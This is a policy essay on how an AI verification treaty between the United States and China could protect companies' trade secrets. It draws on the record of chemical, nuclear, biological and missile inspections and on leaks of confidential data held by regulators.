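China's foreign investment law tells officials to keep foreign investors' trade secrets confidential and bans forced technology transfer. In its January 2020 trade agreement with the United States, China promised more specifically to punish officials who disclose companies' secrets without authority, to ask for no more information than it needs, and to keep competitors from reviewing it. The United States affirmed that its own law already gave equivalent protection. These provisions are probably the best existing text for an AI agreement to build on, but they cover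 what a government learns from companies under its own regulation, not what it learns from another government. In October 2025 the US trade representative opened an investigation into whether China had kept the agreement.

### The view from Beijing

Chinese officials can point to American laws that look much the same to them. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American cloud companies to hand over data they control to US investigators with the right legal papers, even if it is stored abroad. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, lets American agencies compel the same companies to help them spy on foreigners abroad. A Chinese lab that rents foreign data centres from an American firm is exposed to both laws. In 2014 newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the National Security Agency had broken into the servers of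 Huawei, which now makes China's leading AI chips.

American officials say they spy for national security but do not steal secrets to help particular companies. This gives Chinese chip makers little reassurance, because the US government treats their success as a national security problem. If an American agency used a declared chip count to enforce export controls, it could call that use legitimate. The American office that collects chemical plants' declarations is part of the bureau that enforces chip export controls, so China has a concern similar to the one about the industry ministry.

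Congress could also use a Chinese company's declaration in US government files as evidence in a public report. In 2025 a House committee published a report accusing DeepSeek of stealing American technology and spying for Beijing.

### What a treaty statute would have to add

The most basic gap in US law is the lack of a power to collect the data. A statute granting that power would have to cover the owners of data centres and cloud providers as well as developers, because the owners have the chip records. It would also need a warrant procedure, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that a business can generally refuse a safety inspector who has no warrant. A judge can issue a warrant on the basis of a neutral inspection plan, without suspicion of wrongdoing, and the US law on chemical inspections already provides for such warrants.

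Congress would then have to authorise the transfer in a law that names each item and recipient. That would satisfy the Trade Secrets Act and give companies the notice that the *Monsanto* ruling calls for. The ordinary ban on disclosure would still prevent the government from sharing anything not listed.

An AI inspectorate would need its own exception to export control law. American rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export to that person's country, even when it happens in the United States. A Chinese inspector reading training code in a California office might therefore need an export licence. The regulations already contain exceptions for inspectors under the chemical weapons treaty and for the international nuclear inspectorate.

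Compensation is the weakest part of existing law. A company whose secret leaked in China could not normally sue the Chinese government in an American court, because foreign states have immunity for most official acts. It could sue the US government for a taking, but would have as much trouble as a chemical company proving the leak and the loss. American tax law deals with a similar difficulty by setting a minimum payment of $1,000 for each unauthorised disclosure of a tax return, whatever the loss. The right amount for an AI company would be far higher. A statute could also ease the burden of proof, for instance by presuming a leak if a rival in the other country started using a declared secret within a year of the transfer. This would sometimes make taxpayers compensate a company when the rival had discovered the secret independently.

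China would have to change its rules as well. Inspectors would need assurance that officials could not classify a chip count after the treaty had listed it, and Chinese employees would need protection from prosecution for answering permitted questions. Article 36 of the Data Security Law allows data exchanges under a treaty, but it was written with courts and police in mind. Chinese lawmakers would probably need to state that it also covers an international inspectorate.

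Both countries would also have to decide who may read the data after it arrives. The FDA's limit to civil regulatory use is a good starting point, and a treaty could also bar certain offices from ever seeing a declaration, beginning with those that fund AI companies or enforce export controls. Excluding export control offices would be hard for Washington to accept, because an inspector might find smuggled chips and be unable to report them. But without that exclusion, Beijing would have little reason to send an honest count.

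## How well inspectors and governments have kept industrial secrets

Foreign inspectors have visited private nuclear and chemical plants for decades, and there seems to be no public case in which a company proved that an inspector stole its trade secrets. Employees, hackers and intelligence services committed the known thefts, some by breaking into regulators' computers. Inspectors therefore have a better record than the offices that store company files. But the lack of proven cases against inspectors is limited evidence, because a company that loses a secret may never learn how.

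### Playing the spy in Louisiana

Before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, the US government held practice inspections at working chemical plants. At a Monsanto plant in Luling, Louisiana, the team included a Monsanto engineer who didn't know the plant and was assigned to spy on it. After two and a half days of looking at equipment and reading records, the engineer had learned enough about the production process to save a competitor significant development time and money.

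The Office of Technology Assessment (1993), which advised the US Congress on technology, thought this might be a worst case. The engineer did no inspection work, and the hosts supervised the rest of the team more closely. A real spy would have to join the team visiting the right plant and know beforehand what to look for and where. A rival company would find it easier to hire, bribe or blackmail an employee. The office concluded that inspections might increase the threat of industrial espionage only slightly, and that companies could manage it by preparing.

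Preparing for an inspection could be cheap, since a piece of tape over a gauge might do as well as a costly cover. At an earlier practice inspection, the company kept its sensitive drawings in a locked container at the site. The inspectors took away some calculations and sketches for their report, but no confidential drawings or operating procedures.

The comparison with ordinary espionage relied on little data. A 1992 survey went to 5,000 American companies, and 246 replied, including eleven from the chemical industry. Eight of those eleven reported attempts to take their information. They counted 21 incidents and estimated the cost of six of them at $86.25 million. Current or former employees were involved in 37 per cent of the incidents, and foreign firms or governments in 35 per cent. Companies that had suffered a theft were probably more likely to reply, so these figures can't show how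 common theft was. They do suggest that thieves had many other ways to get companies' information.

American regulators generally protected trade secrets well, but the Office of Technology Assessment also described how competitors could infer secrets from files that regulators had released lawfully. A study for the main chemical trade association found that many companies obtained their competitors' regulatory filings under false pretences, through consultants or law firms that didn't name their client. A trained engineer could then combine harmless-looking pieces into a picture of the manufacturing process. An AI national authority would face similar requests for its files.

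### Nearly 4,700 chemical inspections

The OPCW (2015) completed its 3,000th industry inspection on 21 August 2015. The OPCW (2025) lists another 1,682 for 2016 to 2024, which brings the total to at least 4,682. In Britain, OPCW inspectors made 149 visits to chemical plants between 1997 and 2025, not counting those to defence sites, according to figures in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). The department reports that all the 2025 inspections ended without incident.

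China has also hosted many inspections, 710 by March 2025 according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. That total probably includes visits to the sites where Japan abandoned chemical weapons. Chinese officials therefore have long experience of escorting international inspectors, but under an AI treaty they would have to admit Americans to commercial data centres.

These inspections are light. In 2024 the OPCW visited 200 of 5,072 eligible plants, about 4 per cent. According to the UK National Authority's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a team usually has two to four inspectors. Inspections can last up to a day at most plants, and up to four days at plants that handle the riskier Schedule 2 chemicals. The government normally sends three escorts, so each inspector may have one. The team arrives knowing little about the manufacturing process, because companies don't have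 to declare it.

Inspectors also seldom take and analyse samples, their most revealing tool. They did so in only 55 of the 1,923 industry inspections from 2015 to 2024, or about 3 per cent. No member state has ever requested a challenge inspection, the surprise visit that worried companies most. A good record under these conditions can't show how the system would cope with inspectors who stayed for months.

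Fewer states may receive the declarations than the treaty allows. Twice in 2025, the OPCW sent redacted declarations to 35 of its 193 member states through its secure online system (OPCW 2026). Others may get them by other means, but many governments probably don't ask.

### What the OPCW counts as a breach

The OPCW (2025) publishes the number of its own confidentiality incidents that turned into breaches, and grades each breach by its impact on a three-level scale.

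| Year | Industry inspections | Target for breaches | Breaches | Share in the highest impact class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 160 | 15 or fewer | 14 | 0% |
| 2023 | 196 | 15 or fewer | 26 | 4% |
| 2024 | 200 | 14 or fewer | 23 | 4% |

The OPCW recorded 26 breaches in 2023 and 23 in 2024. Four per cent, or one breach, was in its worst class each year, and it missed its overall target in both years. These breaches needn't involve inspections or company data, and many may be clerical. Governments sometimes send confidential files insecurely, for example, and the OPCW recorded 25 handling errors by governments in 2023. After it trained national officials, the number fell to 10 in 2024. If the two counts cover the same kind of event, at least 13 of the 23 breaches in 2024 had some other cause. The published figures don't give that cause or show whether any company lost anything.

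Eight states declared that they possessed chemical weapons, and one of them asked the OPCW to treat its name as Highly Protected. The OPCW's annual report still calls that country "a State Party", although outside experts have identified it as South Korea for years. OPCW staff have kept the name confidential, but the list of the other seven states makes the eighth easier to guess.

The OPCW's Confidentiality Commission, which settles disputes over leaks, seems to have had little to do. In 2016 its members practised responding to a request from two states to intervene (OPCW, 2016). In 2018 they ran another simulated dispute, and the OPCW's deputy head described them as ready to act "if called upon". In 2024 they debated how to keep working in an emergency. None of these accounts mentions a real case.

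Perhaps no leak has been serious enough to need the Commission, but there are other explanations. Under the OPCW's *Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (2013), states and the OPCW itself can start proceedings, but a company can't. The hearings are private. A government might also prefer to raise a leak privately with the Director-General rather than bring a formal case.

### Biological plants

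Governments also held trial inspections in biotechnology in the 1990s, before the inspection protocol failed. Britain ran one at a pharmaceutical pilot plant, Canada and the Netherlands ran one together at a large vaccine factory, and Britain and Brazil later organised a joint practice visit. Participants generally reported that visitors could check what a plant was doing without learning its commercial secrets, as long as the hosts could negotiate what the visitors saw.

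This is weak evidence about theft because the hosts had volunteered, the visitors came from friendly governments, and the organisers mostly wanted inspections to work. Nobody seems to have given a participant the task Monsanto gave its engineer.

In 1994, under an agreement between Russia, Britain and the United States, Russian experts made a less friendly set of visits to American sites, including plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. Russian officials afterwards raised suspicions about a Pfizer site in Indiana, which the US Army had built during the Second World War to fill germ bombs. American drug makers seem to have remembered the episode mainly as a threat to a company's reputation. A public hint that an AI developer's data centre had hosted a forbidden training run could hurt the company as much as a leaked chip count.

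### How the nuclear industry got its secrecy clauses

In the 1960s, West Germany and Japan were building civilian nuclear industries to compete with those of the United States and Britain. They feared that IAEA inspectors would pass their methods to competitors, the same complaint AI companies would make now. In 1967 the American and British governments offered to put their own civilian plants under inspection so that their companies would carry the same burden.

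The negotiators also wrote protections into the standard inspection agreement, which they finished in 1971. It requires the agency to take every precaution to protect commercial secrets. A government can refuse particular inspectors, and it can keep especially sensitive design documents on its own premises for inspectors to read there. If one step of a process is secret, the government can ask the agency to draw a boundary around it, and inspectors then measure the uranium going in and coming out.

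The clauses seem to have worked. Lawrence Scheinman, a scholar of the IAEA, told the Office of Technology Assessment that by 1993 no member state or plant operator had complained that the agency had compromised their trade secrets. The American chemical trade association took this as a sign that the OPCW could probably protect its members' secrets too.

Enrichment plants were harder to inspect without revealing secrets, because the design of their machines is secret. They use gas centrifuges, cylinders that spin very fast to concentrate the type of uranium that reactors and bombs need. Competitors would pay for the design, and so would countries that wanted a bomb. Between 1980 and 1983, six countries with an interest in centrifuge plants worked out a compromise with the inspectors. At a typical plant, inspectors could enter the centrifuge hall 4 to 12 times a year, within two hours of asking.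 They followed an agreed route, looked at the pipes between the machines and measured how enriched the gas inside was, while the centrifuges stayed in their casings.

An operator who wanted to make bomb material would usually have to rearrange pipes or feed the gas through again, and couldn't undo all of that in two hours. Inspectors therefore don't need to understand the centrifuge to know what the plant is making.

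Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist working for a Dutch subcontractor, had already copied plans for European centrifuges in the mid-1970s and taken them home to Pakistan. They became the basis of its bomb programme, and Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The thief was an employee with legitimate access, as the American survey would suggest.

### The covered centrifuges at Resende

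In early 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant in Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, and put panels about two metres high around them. The Brazilian navy had developed the machines, and the government described them as more efficient than foreign designs. The agency wanted more access to make sure the panels didn't hide any way of diverting uranium. The dispute came at an awkward time, because the agency was also pressing Iran to open its enrichment plants.

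After several months of talks, the two sides settled in late 2004. The centrifuges stayed covered, but the inspectors got a better view of the surrounding pipes, valves and connections, so they could track the uranium going in and out. The plant started up in 2006.

Some outside analysts suspected that Brazil's real reason for the panels was that its centrifuges resembled the European designs. If they were right, the panels hid someone else's trade secret. An AI developer that had trained its model with a competitor's stolen code would have the same reason to keep inspectors away, and would also claim to be protecting its own trade secrets.

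The closest AI equivalent is a rule on training compute, which inspectors could check by measuring a site's electricity use and data traffic without seeing its code. Checking a ban on a particular training method would be more like inspecting the centrifuge itself, because inspectors would probably need to see the code.

### Soviet inspectors in Utah

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let the Soviet Union station up to 30 inspectors at a Hercules factory in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile. In return, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk. The arrangement lasted from 1988 to 2001.

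Hercules also made other products at Magna, including motors for missiles that the treaty allowed. The treaty protected this work by keeping the inspectors at the gate and the fence. They could examine vehicles leaving the plant that were big enough to carry a banned missile or its longest stage, but had to let smaller ones pass. The Pentagon also created a programme that helped contractors work out what foreign inspectors might notice and how to hide it. In thirteen years, no public complaint of stolen commercial secrets seems to have come from the factory.

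Magna is a better precedent for AI than a one-day chemical inspection, because the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would also keep inspectors at a private site for long periods. But watching a gate works well for missiles because they are too large to hide. The equivalent at a data centre is monitoring the cables, where Cankaya and colleagues would put their taps.

### When governments use the inspectors

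In the worst known abuse of an inspection mission, American intelligence agencies used the United Nations' own monitoring system to eavesdrop on Iraq's military in the 1990s. According to newspaper reports, American technicians who built the radio links for the UN's cameras hid equipment in them that picked up military communications, and the UN's inspectors didn't know. Inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, before the reports appeared, and stayed away for four years. The body that replaced the mission employed its staff directly, whereas its predecessor had borrowed most of its inspectors from governments.

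No company's secrets were at stake, but the method would suit AI very well. A monitoring device in a data centre would sit close to the industry's most valuable traffic, and the government that supplied the device would be the most likely to steal from it. Baker and colleagues address this risk directly by proposing that each side take apart a random sample of the devices. Hiring inspectors directly would help less, since a secret service can recruit people whoever employs them.

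Iraq is also a case where company data leaked. In December 2002 the Iraqi government gave the UN a declaration of about 12,000 pages, which named foreign companies that had supplied its weapons programmes. UN officials removed the names from the version they gave the ten elected members of the Security Council, but the five permanent members had the full text. Within two weeks a German newspaper was publishing the names of dozens of German and American companies. Few governments held the full text, so the leak should have been easy to trace, but nobody publicly identified its source.

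The IAEA has had similar trouble with political secrets. Its confidential reports on Iran regularly reach journalists soon after the 35 governments on its board receive them. In 2016 the Associated Press described a confidential document on Iran's long-term enrichment plans; Iran complained, and the agency denied being the source. Iranian officials have also accused inspectors of helping the killers of Iranian nuclear scientists, without public proof. Outsiders can seldom tell whether such accusations are true, and the Office of Technology Assessment warned in 1993 that a government with something to hide could falsely accuse honest inspectors of spying to intimidate them.

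### Hackers

Dutch officials caught four Russian military intelligence officers beside the OPCW's headquarters in April 2018, with a car full of equipment for breaking into its wireless network. An intruder got into the building in December 2021. The OPCW reports that sophisticated attacks on its staff continued in 2024, and that it still needed €6 million of work, including a new fence, to meet the UN's minimum standards for physical security. A new AI agency would hold more valuable files and would probably also have to argue for its security budget.

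Thieves have done better against regulators that hold company data:

- Hackers got into the US Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system in 2016 and read companies' results before publication. Traders made about $4 million from them.
- In late 2020 hackers took documents about the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine from the European Medicines Agency, which was reviewing it. Some of the documents appeared online in January 2021, and the agency said that someone had altered them first.
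- In January 2024 hackers entered an American government system that held chemical plants' security plans. Officials found no evidence that they had copied the files, but warned the companies that they might have.

Hackers have also targeted the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which collects the American chemical declarations and enforces chip export controls. In 2006 the bureau replaced hundreds of computers after an attack that officials traced to China. In 2023 Chinese hackers read the email of the commerce secretary, who oversees the bureau. If a national authority collected American companies' chip counts in one place, a Chinese spy might be able to steal them even without a treaty.

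This supports the plans that leave data at the company's site and give the authority a hash. The OPCW's practice of storing files under a code would protect AI companies less, because a thief who read that a site had 200,000 chips could guess the owner.

### What carries over to AI

A. Q. Khan took stolen centrifuge plans home to Pakistan in 1975, and the country still needed years to produce bomb-grade uranium. A delay like that gives victims some time to sue and governments some time to impose export controls, but copied model weights would leave almost none. Copied training code would leave more time than weights but less than centrifuge plans, since a rival would still need chips and data to train a model.

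The argument that spies would struggle to get onto the right team is also weaker for AI. A dishonest OPCW inspector doesn't choose which of more than 5,000 plants to inspect, whereas an AI inspector would have only a handful of companies to cover, each with secrets worth a great deal to the others. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the American and Chinese governments would place their own inspectors at the training sites, so neither would have to infiltrate an inspection team.

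On the other hand, the office's point about easier methods probably still holds. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with copying hundreds of confidential files about AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. As long as employees can do this, stealing secrets through an escorted inspector is harder. If AI companies tighten their internal security, as many people urge them to, inspections could become the weakest point in their protection.

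The nuclear record is most reassuring about inventories. Plant operators have filed lists of their nuclear material for half a century, and a list of a data centre's chips resembles those lists much more than a training recipe does. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for AI counterparts to 24 of the IAEA's tools, and matches the nuclear lists to a confidential list of the hardware in a data centre. Krawec thinks developers might be more willing to take part if the list stayed secret, but rates the idea as hard to carry out for now because no international body has the power to demand such a list.

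### How much a lack of complaints can prove

The first sign of a theft is often a similar product at a suspiciously low price, which doesn't show who stole the secret. Suppose that a company notices a theft, traces it to an inspection and complains in public with probability d, and that the N chemical inspections so far have produced no such complaint. Then, with 95 per cent confidence, the share of inspections that involved a theft is at most about

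3 / (N × d)

With N at 4,682 and every theft coming to light, the upper limit on the theft rate is 0.06 per cent, or about three thefts in all. If only one theft in a hundred comes to light, the limit rises to 6.4 per cent, or 300 thefts. The absence of known thefts is consistent with either limit. In AI, d, the share of thefts that come to light, might be even lower, because a rival's sudden progress could come from a published paper, a new employee or its own idea.

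Researchers could gather better evidence, some of it without relying on complaints. The OPCW selects many of the plants it inspects partly at random, so researchers could compare inspected plants with similar uninspected ones and see whether competitors copied the inspected ones more often in the following years. Patents, new suppliers and falling prices would all be clues to copying. The comparison would miss a few small thefts but might detect a rate of several per cent.

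Historians could also search old intelligence files for informants inside the IAEA, which had inspectors from both sides of the Cold War. Economists have already used the records of East Germany's secret police to estimate how much industrial espionage raised the country's productivity.

The OPCW staff's annual reports on confidentiality would take less effort to use. The agenda for a March meeting of the OPCW's Executive Council lists a report on the handling of confidential information in 2025 (OPCW, 2026). A version that left out names but described what kind of data leaked and how would be far more informative for negotiators than a yearly count of breaches.

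For AI, the most useful test would be to repeat the Luling exercise at a data centre with a professional spy, ordinary escorts and the equipment covers that a real treaty would allow. Independent engineers would then try to reproduce the developer's methods from the spy's notes, while a second group worked from public information alone. The difference between the two groups' times would measure how much the visit revealed. Companies would have to volunteer their sites, and might offer only those with little to steal.

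A treaty body could keep testing whether governments protect confidential data after the agreement began. It could give each government a slightly different copy of a declaration, varying a minor detail such as the wording of a site description. If a copy leaked, the wording would identify the government that had received it. But this would not detect a ministry that secretly told a favoured company what the declaration said without handing over the document.
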